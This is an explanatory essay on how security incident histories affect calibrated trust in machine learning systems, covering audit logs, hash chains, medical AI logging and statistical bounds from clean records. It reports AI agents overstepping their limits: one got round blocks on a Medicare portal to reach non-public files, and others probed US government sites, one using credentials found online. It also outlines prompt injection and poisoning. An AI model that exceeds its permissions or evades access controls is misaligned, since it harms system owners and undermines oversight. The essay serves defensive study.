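# How security track records shape trust in machine learning systems

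## What a security track record is and what it means to trust a system

A security track record is the visible history of a system's or company's security incidents and how the company handled them. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made its GPT-5.6 models available for US government work in August 2026, weeks after one of them had taken part in an autonomous digital attack. A government office that already used ChatGPT had to decide whether the attack was a reason to stop using it.

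The office could judge the product by its authorisation from FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, and by its history. A machine learning system learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Does such a history change how willing people and organisations are to rely on one of these systems, and should it? The answers can differ because people may ignore a record that ought to worry them, or drop a service over an incident that is weak evidence about its safety.

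### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when its failure could harm them. The idea comes from research on organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to a second party's actions because it expects the second to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the second. This became the most widely used definition. Trust requires something to be at stake, so a person who asks a chatbot for a limerick does not need to trust it. The clause about monitoring fits AI services well, since a hospital that sends records to a model in the cloud cannot monitor the provider's servers.

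Trustworthiness is how far the system actually deserves that trust. Mayer and colleagues use the word for what the trusting party perceives. The meaning here is closer to the one in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019), which calls a technology trustworthy if its properties justify placing trust in it.

People rely on a system when they use it, follow its output, or give it data or permissions. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people work with automated equipment, Lee and See (2004) describe a chain in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. They define trust as the attitude, one step before the willingness that Mayer and colleagues call trust, and reliance as the act. They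 separate the two because workload, lack of time and a person's confidence in their own skill also affect reliance, and a researcher who equates reliance with trust will mistake the effects of these factors for trust.

People can use a system without trusting it. A clerk might use an AI assistant every day even though she thinks it leaks information, because her employer has built it into the office's only records system. Mayer and colleagues describe the same behavior between coworkers, where an employee cooperates with someone he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish that person for any betrayal, or because he has no alternative. Toreini and colleagues expect that people may also use AI services they do not fully trust if they see no other option.

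Suppose a law firm has used an assistant for a year without trouble, and the partners trust it completely. The assistant would follow any instruction that a stranger hid in a document, but so far no stranger has sent one. The partners' trust and reliance are high and the assistant's record is spotless, but its trustworthiness is low.

Usage figures do not measure trust. Customers may stay with a provider after a breach because they have forgiven the provider, because they never heard about the breach, or because they have no alternative.

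### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust matches what the system can do. Over-trust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to misuse. Lee and See's examples are pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground. Under-trust, which Lee and See call "distrust", falls short of the system's capabilities and leads to disuse. They give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit of automation.

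Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, turned this into a calculation inside a working chatbot. At each moment *t* their software estimates the user's trust, *H*, and the system's trustworthiness, *M*, both between 0 and 1, and takes the difference:

Δ = *H* − *M*

A user's trust counts as well calibrated if the size of Δ stays within a chosen threshold. Beyond that threshold, a positive Δ means over-trust and a negative Δ means under-trust.

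Suppose a company's staff trust an assistant at 0.8 when its security merits 0.6, and the threshold for miscalibrated trust is 0.15. The gap of 0.2 exceeds the threshold, so they over-trust it. The provider then discloses a breach and repairs the weakness behind it. The assistant's trustworthiness rises to 0.7, but the staff's trust drops to 0.4. The gap is now −0.3, so they under-trust the assistant even though it is more secure than before.

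These numbers are invented, and the formula is difficult to use in practice because nobody can measure *M* directly. In the prototype, which Ding and colleagues ran through 144 interaction steps in hiring, finance and law, an observer judges each event. The estimate starts from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task, which they report is a departure from the design requirements. The estimate of *H* is also a problem because it depends mostly on reliance, measured by whether the user accepts the chatbot's output (a weight of about 0.85, against 0.15 for the user's own ratings).

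The trouble with *M* is worse for security than for an autopilot. An autopilot's failures tend to show up in use, and experience gives the crew a rough gauge. But a security weakness can go unnoticed through years of good service until somebody looks for it.

Trust can also be too coarse. Lee and See call trust poorly resolved when large differences between systems make little difference to how far a person trusts them, as with someone who trusts every AI service about equally. They call trust specific when it is tied to a particular function or a particular time. Being this specific is hard for anyone reading a security record. A leak of stored conversations is evidence about how the provider stores conversations, but much weaker evidence about whether its newest agent stays within its permissions.

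### Where trust in a provider comes from

Trust depends on history, some of it second-hand. Lee and See note that reputation and gossip shape people's trust in parties they have never dealt with. Toreini and colleagues distinguish initial trust, which people form from first impressions, from the continuing trust that comes later. They list data breaches and privacy leaks among the typical events that may shift continuing trust.

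What do people look for in that history? From a review of earlier work Mayer and colleagues drew three grounds of trust.

- **Ability** is skill within some domain. It does not travel: a company can be excellent at training models and poor at guarding them.
- **Integrity** is the trusting party's perception that the other keeps to principles it finds acceptable. Past consistency counts towards it, and so does the match between words and deeds.
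- **Benevolence** is the belief that the other party wants to do the trusting party good, apart from any profit in it.

Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues describe a potential mentor who is highly skilled and known for honesty but has no particular attachment to the junior employee. The employee might not confess a mistake to him.

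A security incident affects all of these grounds for trust, often in different directions. The breach is evidence about the provider's ability. A prompt and accurate account is evidence of its integrity, and a warning to customers that costs the provider money is evidence of benevolence. Ability and integrity can vary separately, since skilled engineers can hide a breach and an honest firm can suffer one every few months. Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before the trusting party has much evidence of benevolence. This is a theoretical proposition from a model of one person's trust in another. If it holds for companies, honest disclosure should matter a great deal to customers who know a provider mainly from the news.

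Mayer and colleagues meant their definition for a party that others perceive as acting of its own will. That fits a company, but benevolence is an odd quality to attribute to software. For automation, Lee and See use three parallel bases of trust: performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that). A list of past incidents mostly gives information about performance. Lee and See also cite findings that trust with a single basis tends to be fragile, and that trust based on an understanding of motives is less so. A customer who trusts a service only because nothing has gone wrong yet is relying on performance alone, so that trust tends to be fragile.

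### How a machine learning system can be compromised

A security incident is an event that breaches a system's confidentiality (who can read its data), integrity (whether its data and outputs are correct) or availability (whether it runs). The term also covers cases where an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, acts on systems it has no permission to access.

Machine learning adds weak points to those of ordinary software. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) traces many of them to the assumption that the data a model encounters in use will resemble its training data. His example is an insurer's model that sorts applicants into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, or low risk. Given the records of someone who is merely nearsighted, the model must still pick one of the three, and attackers deliberately look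 for such inputs.

The main kinds of compromise are these:

- An attacker can manipulate an input so that the model gives a wrong answer, for instance so that a detector passes malicious network traffic.
- Someone can poison the training data, and the model then learns a fault along with its task.
- An outsider can extract a working copy of the model, or private data from its training.
- Intruders can breach the computers that host the model, as they would any others, and reach whatever is stored there.
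- A web page or an email can contain hidden instructions, which a language model then follows as if its user had given them.
- An agent can exceed its permissions while it pursues a legitimate task, with no attacker involved at all.

Papernot's talk covers the first four. The last two concern language models and agents, so a record from before those systems came into use contains almost nothing about them.

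Some compromises are also harder to detect than others. An intruder on a server may leave entries in a log, but a person who copies a model may only have queried it, and in 2018 Papernot found it unclear how to distinguish such queries from those of ordinary users. A security track record will therefore tend to overrepresent conspicuous kinds of compromise.

### What goes into the record, and what stays out

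An entry in a security track record covers what happened, who found it, how soon the provider told the people affected, and what was fixed. On 18 June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent got round the blocks on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. OpenAI discovered this in its own later review, and a minister asked for the portal's data to move to a better-protected platform, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agency heard of the intrusion on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported. The entry would be different if OpenAI had told the agency the morning after the intrusion, or if the Australians had found it themselves.

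People count vulnerabilities and near misses as well as incidents. A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit, whether or not anybody has. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but caused no harm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), Transluce, a firm that evaluates AI systems, said that agents which appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website, which OpenAI had not confirmed. If Transluce is right, that was a near miss. The distinction matters because the number of known vulnerabilities rises with how hard people search, so a provider that pays outsiders to search may well publish a longer list than a careless rival.

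Users see only some of a system's security events. An event reaches them only if somebody detects it, judges it serious enough to report, and reports it publicly, and some events drop out at each of these steps.

Detection often fails, at customers as well as providers, and a company cannot disclose what it never logged. LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI* reports that in a survey of 400 security decision-makers at British and American companies, only 48% could produce records of the types of information that had left through AI tools. BlackFog, a cybersecurity firm with an interest in such findings, commissioned the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

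Next, someone has to judge whether an event counts as an incident, and that is usually the provider. OpenAI said that none of its agents' activity on US government websites that summer amounted to a breach, though one agent had used login credentials it found online to reach public census data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. Whether that was an incident depends on whether finding a credential counts as having permission, and a provider that decides it does can leave the event out of its track record.

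Providers may also disclose incidents late. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked and was taking them in order of severity, the Hindustan Times reported. That is a sensible way to run a review, but it means that the public record lags behind the private one, and customers cannot tell by how much. A short list of incidents may mean that little happened, that nobody was looking, or that the provider has not yet disclosed what it found.

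People disagree about how useful a security track record is. Some, following a suggestion by Papernot, think a complete record of compromises would help make a machine learning system acceptable to its users. Others think sensitive uses such as medicine, vehicles and public services need evidence of security that even a clean record of past incidents cannot give. Still others think the record makes little difference because users cannot or will not act on it.

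## The view that a full record of compromises makes a system acceptable

Nobody can build a computer system that attackers will never breach. On this view, a system is still acceptable if every breach leaves a trace and the people affected find out about it.

The view combines two design principles that were already old when Papernot applied them to machine learning. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder described how to protect information on shared computers. Testers who tried to break into the general-purpose systems of the time had always succeeded. Security is also a negative requirement, so proving that unauthorised use cannot happen means showing that the proof anticipates every threat. Since no one knew how to build a large system without flaws, Saltzer and Schroeder offered principles for making flaws fewer and less serious.

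### The two principles of 1975

Psychological acceptability is one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight main principles. An interface should be so easy to use that people routinely apply the protection correctly. The protection should also match the user's own idea of what she wants to protect, because people make mistakes when they have to translate their wishes into an unfamiliar language. A file-sharing menu that offers "only me", "my team" and "everyone" fits the principle better than one that requires permission codes. The principle does not address whether the user trusts the computer, and a person can use the protection correctly without trusting it.

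Compromise recording is the idea that a mechanism that reliably records a breach can replace a more elaborate one that prevents all loss. It comes from physical security, and Saltzer and Schroeder listed it separately as a principle that applies "only imperfectly to computer systems". A commander who knows that the enemy has seen a battle plan can draw up another. An unbreakable padlock on a flimsy cabinet will not keep a thief out, but he has to damage the cabinet to get in, and the next person who uses it will notice. The nearest equivalent on computers was the date and time of last use, which many systems recorded for each file. An owner who saw that somebody had opened her file in the middle of the night would know to investigate.

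Saltzer and Schroeder doubted the approach of recording compromises because an intruder on a computer usually breaks nothing physical, and a clever one can undo the logical damage, including any record of the tampering that the computer keeps. This made it hard to guarantee that anyone would discover a breach, so designers rarely used the approach.

Knowing about a breach helps most when the owner can replace what the intruder saw, as when a company changes a stolen password the same day. It helps less when the intruder saw a patient's diagnosis, which she cannot change.

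### From ease of use to willingness to rely

Security researchers took up several of the 1975 principles but mostly neglected psychological acceptability. Zurko and Simon tried to revive it in *User-Centered Security* (1996), having found only two published studies since 1985 that applied usability methods to secure systems. Saltzer and Schroeder had worried that users would make mistakes. Part of Zurko and Simon's argument was that people also will not buy or use security products they cannot understand. They were challenging a common belief, described by Bishop (2005) in *Psychological Acceptability Revisited*, that strong security has to be complex and therefore difficult to use.

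Continued use became part of the definition in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999). Security software is usable, on this definition, if the people who are expected to use it:

- reliably know which security tasks they need to perform,
- can work out how to perform them,
- do not make dangerous errors, and
- are comfortable enough with the interface to go on using it.

Whitten and Tygar tested PGP 5.0, an email encryption program, on twelve experienced email users who had 90 minutes each. Only a third of them signed and encrypted a message correctly. Three sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them seemed to think that PGP had encrypted it automatically. Many were so frustrated that Whitten and Tygar thought they would probably have given up on PGP in real life. This small test supports the claim that confusing protection puts people off. It gives no direct evidence about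 logs, because logs run in the background while people operate PGP themselves.

Jiang and Senge (2020), in *Usable Security for ML Systems in Mental Health*, widened the idea again. Their framework starts from psychological acceptability and adds requirements for winning users' trust and recovering from incidents. They argue that many people are already suspicious of machine learning and that clumsy security makes this worse. In one of their examples, a therapy chatbot makes users solve a series of CAPTCHA puzzles to prove they are human. A user with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder may fail to finish them and conclude that the service was never meant to help.

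Jiang and Senge also discuss software that diagnoses patients from brain images. They suggest a side bar that shows the psychiatrist recent access activity, much like the date of last use in 1975. After an incident, they want a chronology of the events that led to it and a record of every change to the affected data or model between the incident and its discovery. They suggest that users might also see this account, to help rebuild their trust. They had not yet tried the proposal on users.

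The older meaning of acceptability is still in use. *Saltzer & Schroeder for 2030* (Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid, 2024) judged the psychological acceptability of password-storage code written by ChatGPT by how easily an ordinary developer could use the software library it relied on. An automatic log does little for acceptability in this sense, because it works without the user's involvement and so cannot help her apply a protection correctly. If a complete record makes a system acceptable, it does so in the later sense, by making people more willing to depend on the system because they expect to be told when something goes wrong.

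### Papernot's case for auditing

Papernot brought the two principles together in his 2018 talk. His argument runs as follows:

1. Attackers choose whichever attack works best, so security needs guarantees about the worst case. Machine learning researchers usually measure average performance on test data.
2. Such guarantees are incomplete for machine learning, partly because methods for checking ordinary programs do not carry over well. One common measure of a check's thoroughness is how many lines of a program it ran. A single prediction runs almost every line of a neural network's code, so the measure reveals little about what the network has learned.
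3. Many models answer queries from almost anyone, as a search engine does, so the operator cannot simply keep attackers out.
4. Auditing, which means logging what happens and analysing the logs afterwards, can partly make up for this by identifying threats that the earlier checks missed.
5. Auditing may also raise the cost of an attack for anyone who wants to go undetected, and it may make the security of the system more acceptable to people "if a complete record of compromise is achieved".

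The economics of security support this argument. In Papernot's slides for a 2019 workshop he quotes the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who described practical security as a balance between the cost of protection and the risk of loss:

risk of loss = probability of a loss × cost of recovering from it

Prevention makes a compromise less likely, and a good record reduces the cost of recovering from one. An operator whose log shows that an intruder opened 300 customers' files can warn those customers, whereas an operator with no log may have to warn every customer and rebuild the whole system. If no one knows how to improve prevention much further, it is sensible to spend more on better records.

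Papernot does not spell out why a complete record would make people more accepting. One plausible reason is that it makes the absence of bad news informative. Suppose that the probability of a compromise in a given year is *p*, and that the log captures a compromise with probability *c*. If the log shows nothing and never raises false alarms, the probability that a compromise happened anyway is

*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)]

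If *p* is 10% and the log captures half of all compromises, an empty log lowers the probability of a compromise only to about 5%. If the log captures 90% of them, the probability falls to about 1%, and if it captures all of them, the probability falls to zero. So an empty log is very reassuring only if the log captures all or nearly all compromises.

Users do not know *c*, and the operator may not know it either, because estimating it requires finding compromises that the log missed. The value of *c* also depends on the attacker. A log might capture 95% of clumsy attacks but hardly any by someone who has studied what it records. The argument therefore depends mostly on the condition that the record is complete. Papernot's 2019 slides omit this condition and list acceptability simply as a benefit of auditing.

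### Auditing a privacy budget

Papernot's best-developed example concerns the privacy of training data. It rests on differential privacy, a mathematical definition of how little an algorithm's output may depend on any one person's data. Let *M* be a training algorithm, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

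Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

The number ε (epsilon) measures how much one record can affect the results, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0, every result is as likely with a given patient's record as without it. The record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 times at ε = 1, and about 148 times at ε = 5. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows and whatever method they use, including methods nobody has invented yet.

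Training can use up this protection a little at a time, so developers treat ε as a budget. A program called the moments accountant estimates how much of it they have spent. Papernot shows it at work in PATE, a method he helped to develop:

- The developers split the sensitive data into separate parts and train one "teacher" model on each.
- The teachers vote on how to label new, public examples, and the method adds random noise to the counts.
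- A "student" model learns from the winning labels. Outsiders can reach only the student.
- The system saves the vote counts for each label, and the accountant uses them to work out how much privacy the developers have spent.

Suppose 100 teachers vote on whether a scan shows a tumour. Each patient's record went to only one teacher, so removing it can change only one vote. If the vote is 95 to 5, that change wouldn't affect the result, so releasing the label loses little privacy. A vote of 51 to 49 could become a tie, so releasing that label loses more privacy because it might reveal something about a single patient. In follow-up work, Papernot and his colleagues released a label only when the teachers agreed strongly, which reduced the privacy loss and made the labels more accurate.

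The privacy accountant provides a real audit, which works because differential privacy supplies an exact requirement to check. But it calculates a limit on what training could have leaked, whether or not anyone ever attacks the model, rather than recording compromises. The developers whose training it tracks are also not trying to falsify the result. That result goes to the person who trains the model, so a patient would have to hear it from the developer and would need to know what ε means.

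### Suspicious queries and refused inputs

Detecting attacks on a finished model is harder. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a person's record was in the training data, which could reveal, for example, that the person had been a patient at a certain clinic. Papernot suggests logging every query that matches a training record exactly or very closely, and raising an alarm when many arrive within a short time.

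At a hospital, the alarm could flag doctors and miss attackers. If the model was trained on the hospital's own patients, a doctor who looks up several of them again may send the same queries the alarm is meant to catch. An attacker could spread his queries over several months so that they look ordinary, as the queries of someone copying a model may. A stricter alarm catches more attackers but also flags more doctors.

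A developer can train a secret response into a model as a watermark, then query a suspected stolen copy to see whether it gives the same response. This works only if the developer can find the system running the copy.

Some attacks leave clues in the input itself. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, a method Papernot discusses, searches the training data for the examples whose internal representations in the model are most similar to that of the new input. If nearly all of these examples have the predicted label, the training data support the prediction. If their labels are mixed, the system can refuse to answer. This check is meant to be more reliable than the model's own confidence, which attackers can manipulate.

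The same examples can explain the refusal. With this method, Papernot's insurance model could decline to classify the nearsighted applicant and show the clerk that the closest past applicants were a mix of cancer, diabetes and low-risk cases. The clerk might accept that more readily than a bare error message. However, Papernot did not test this on users, and it conflicts with privacy because the examples shown to the clerk are other people's medical records.

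### What a complete record requires

Papernot himself considered compromise recording particularly difficult for machine learning, because researchers don't understand well how a model's training shapes its behaviour on new inputs. He also expected attackers to target the logs, and he left the job of making them tamperproof to traditional computer security.

Keeping a reliable record has become more urgent with AI agents. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that malicious add-ons can overwrite. It recommends letting only the underlying software write to the log, and storing the log so that entries can be added but not changed. It also lists what the log should cover, including incoming messages, permission checks, use of credentials, changes to the agent's memory and network requests.

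A common way to expose tampering is a hash chain. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of some data. Each new entry in the log, *e*ₙ, gets a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

If an intruder changes the tenth entry, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any fingerprint after it. The intruder could recalculate them all, so the operator needs to keep a recent fingerprint somewhere the intruder cannot reach. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that do this with a public log or a shared ledger, so that an attacker who takes over an agent cannot erase the evidence unnoticed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) applies the method to agents that work on long tasks and draws on older research, citing a 1997 report on secure audit logs. The method largely addresses Saltzer and Schroeder's worry about the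 clever intruder who covers his tracks.

A hash chain protects only what reaches the log, however. If an agent opens a file and nothing records it, the chain stays intact. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether a log stays complete when a system is busy. It cites guidance that each entry should record the agent, the person who authorised it, the data it used, what it did and whether the rules allowed that action. The system should also write each entry at the time of the event, because an agent that reports on its own work only at the end can leave things out. The EU's AI Act also requires automatic logging for high-risk systems. The BlackFog survey suggests that many organisations are far from this standard.

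A full log of an agent's work is also a valuable target because it may hold the task, the agent's intermediate reasoning and other people's personal data, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes keeping the inputs and outputs of every component, sharing fuller logs with investigators and putting redacted versions in incident reports. That is reasonable, but the public does not see the complete record, so users have to trust whoever redacted it.

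*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls on developers to build interfaces where people can inspect what an agent did on their behalf. This would help a user find out why an agent sent a particular email, but not that an intruder had copied the provider's database, because the copying is not part of the agent's work.

Engineers have made records harder to alter and have better specified what they should contain. They have not shown that any log captures every compromise, so the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that good records make breaches easier to repair and some attacks harder to hide. Papernot's talk includes no user study, so it does not test whether such records make people more willing to rely on the system.

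### A hospital example

Suppose a clinician in an intensive care unit uses a model that scores each patient's risk of deteriorating. On Monday, an attacker interferes with the system so that some very sick patients receive low scores. What would the hospital's log have to contain for her to find this out on Tuesday?

A good starting point is MedLog, a standard for recording each use of a medical AI model, which Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose. Each record has nine fields:

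- a header with the time and an event number
- the model and its version
- the user or program that called it
- the patient or other subject
- the inputs
- internal material, such as documents the model retrieved
- the output
- what happened afterwards
- feedback from users

Programs send these entries through a write-only channel. They send the first one when the model starts work, so a record exists even if the prediction fails.

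MedLog can reveal problems that staff cannot see. In a pilot at the University Hospital of Bern, it produced 223,840 records from 212 patients over 114 days. The records showed that the model's risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the age of a patient's last laboratory test rose from under 2 hours to over 22, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A clinician might have taken the falling score as a sign of improvement, when the model was responding to old data.

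That was an honest fault, which repeated itself over months and left a pattern. An attacker might interfere for a single day, and he could do so at several points. The log would need different evidence for each:

| Where the attacker interferes | What the log needs | Where a MedLog record could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory values on their way to the model | The values the model received, and a separate copy from the laboratory | The hospital may store only a reference to the data. If the attacker restores the true values later, the reference leads to those. |
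| The model itself | A fingerprint of the model file behind each score | The record names the model and version, and a tampered file could keep the same name. |
| A document that a language model reads | The full text the model retrieved | This belongs to an optional field, which the hospital may fill in for only a sample of cases. |
| The score on its way to the screen | The score the model produced and the score the screen displayed | Software that records the score as it leaves the model would miss a later change. |

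Some of these gaps come from sensible choices. Noori and colleagues allow references in place of raw data to protect patients' privacy, and sampling to save storage. One of their pilots produced 2.9 million records. But keeping fewer detailed records can help an attacker. If the hospital kept them only for patients with high scores, an attacker who lowered his victims' scores would also remove those patients from the detailed log.

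Even with all this evidence, somebody has to compare the entries. The hospital could check the laboratory's values against the ones the model received, find that eleven patients' results did not match, and run an untampered copy of the model on the correct values. The log would also have to show which clinicians saw the false scores and, ideally, what they did next. The hospital would need all of this before anyone could tell the clinician that four of her patients had received false scores and that she had moved one of them out of intensive care.

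The hospital would also have to decide how much evidence to wait for before alerting clinicians. In Bern, an automatic check for differences in the model's accuracy between men and women briefly crossed its warning threshold, and Noori and colleagues think small patient numbers were the likely cause. If the hospital alerts clinicians every time this happens, they may start to ignore the alerts, but if it waits until it is certain, they may not hear about a problem with the scores until days later.

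## The view that sensitive uses need more than a clean record

On this view, a clean security record might be enough for a service that suggests recipes, but not for medicine, vehicles or public services. A clean record of any realistic length is compatible with a risk that would be unacceptable in those sensitive uses. For example, if a hospital's AI assistant has handled 10,000 patient records and nobody has found a leak, the hospital should still ask for assurance. Assurance is evidence and argument, gathered before or during use, that the system meets a stated security requirement.

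Even a complete log would show only that no compromise has happened so far, but the hospital needs to know how likely one is next year.

### How much a clean record can support

Suppose that each use of a system leads to a compromise with the same probability *p*, independently of every other use. The probability of *n* clean uses in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that still fits the record reasonably well, set this probability to 5%:

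(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system's chance of being compromised in each use were above about 3/*n*, a run of *n* clean uses would happen less than one time in twenty. So 10,000 clean uses support only the claim that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a hospital group that used the system on a million records a year could have 300 compromises annually. Supporting a claim of less than one in a million would take about 3 million clean uses.

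The hospital may prefer a prediction to a bound. One way to get it is to treat every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start (a uniform prior) and then update on the record. After *n* clean uses, the probability that the next *m* uses will also be clean is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

For the next use alone, *m* = 1 and the probability is almost 1. For another run as long as the first, *m* = *n* and the probability is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or about one half. So after 10,000 clean uses, the next use is 99.99% likely to be clean, but the chance that the next 10,000 will all be clean is only about 50%.

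*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached the same conclusion for software that runs continuously. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the observer started with no useful opinion about it, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀.

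Critical systems on civil aircraft had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. For a clean record alone to give an even chance of another billion hours without such a failure, it must already cover a billion hours, or about 114,000 years on a single computer. The requirement is sensible, because even at that failure rate, 1,000 aircraft with a working life of 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure among them.

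An observer who already had good reason to trust the software could accept a shorter test, but nearly all of the confidence would have to come from those prior reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want a median of a million hours before the first failure but can test for only a thousand, so they essentially have to believe, before testing begins, that the software meets the target.

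A supplier's success with earlier products may not be enough reason to trust a new one in a sensitive use. If a company has built *n* products and all of them met the requirement, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next one will too. After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh product falls short. This calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure such similarity for software, so a provider's clean record with chatbots is weak evidence about its first agent.

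### Test miles for driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies these limits to cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

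Stronger claims take much longer to test. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a study would need about 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Common harms are easier to study. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles, or two months of driving, would show that the cars are no worse on injuries.

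Fleets have since covered much greater distances. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about 3 such crashes instead of about 58, which is strong evidence about crashes this serious.

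The evidence about deaths alone would be much weaker. At the 2013 national rate, 271.3 million miles of human driving would involve about three deaths, so even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's lowest threshold.

In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger compared driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They used data from about 50 million driverless Waymo miles and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' overall, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

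A record also depends on the conditions in which a company collected it. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have pointed out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads it has mapped in advance, so the figures are little evidence of how safely the cars would drive on a country lane. Before releasing new software, Waymo decides whether it is safe enough using evidence other than its crash record. It uses the record afterwards to check that this method works.

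### Why attackers make the record less informative

Unlike the road conditions a car meets, an attacker's inputs are chosen to make the system fail, so *p* is not a fixed property of the system. Littlewood and Strigini warn that past failures predict future ones only if the conditions of use stay similar, and attackers can change those conditions at will.

The effect is easier to see if we split *p* into two parts. Let *a* be the share of uses that are serious attacks, and let *s* be the probability that such an attack succeeds. If ordinary use never causes a compromise, then

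*p* = *a* × *s*

A clean record limits only the product of the rate of serious attacks and *s*, the chance that such an attack succeeds. If 300 capable attackers have tried and failed, *s* is probably below about 1%. If only three have tried, *s* could be as high as 63% at the same level of confidence, even if the system has also served ten million harmless requests. An estimate of *s* therefore depends on the number of serious attacks, which the operator rarely knows. Attacks may also increase suddenly, for instance when a hospital starts to store something worth stealing.

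Attackers also improve, and they can do so without the provider seeing. Papernot describes how someone can query a model, train a substitute on its outputs and look for harmful inputs on the substitute. These inputs often work on the original too, because different models tend to make many of the same mistakes. The failed attempts happen on the attacker's own computer, so the provider's record may stay clean until the first attack that works.

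Attackers can also usually adapt to a defence once it is in place. If a system refuses to answer below a set level of confidence, an attacker can look for inputs that score above it. Attackers have repeatedly adapted to and defeated defences that researchers had reported as strong.

Two other assumptions behind the 3/*n* bound fail in practice:

- **Independence.** A hidden instruction that works on one customer's assistant will probably work on every copy of it. Compromises would then arrive together, so 10,000 clean uses are less reassuring than 10,000 separate trials.
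- **A stable system.** A model update changes the system that the record describes. If a service has two million uses a month and replaces its model every month, the record of the current version never supports a claim stronger than about 1.5 in a million, even after ten spotless years.

The records of earlier versions still provide some evidence about a new one, but how much depends on how similar the versions are. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the same difficulty with bug fixes, which can introduce new faults of unpredictable severity. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

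A long history of repairs may be less reassuring than it seems, because testers tend to find the common faults first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from tests of a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

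A fault that occurs very rarely in ordinary use hardly matters for reliability, but it might matter a great deal for security, because an attacker who finds it can trigger it every time.

A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety when compromises can go undetected, because those compromises never appear in it. If staff notice only one compromise in ten, the bound of 3/*n* becomes 30/*n*.

### Can any observation show that a system is secure?

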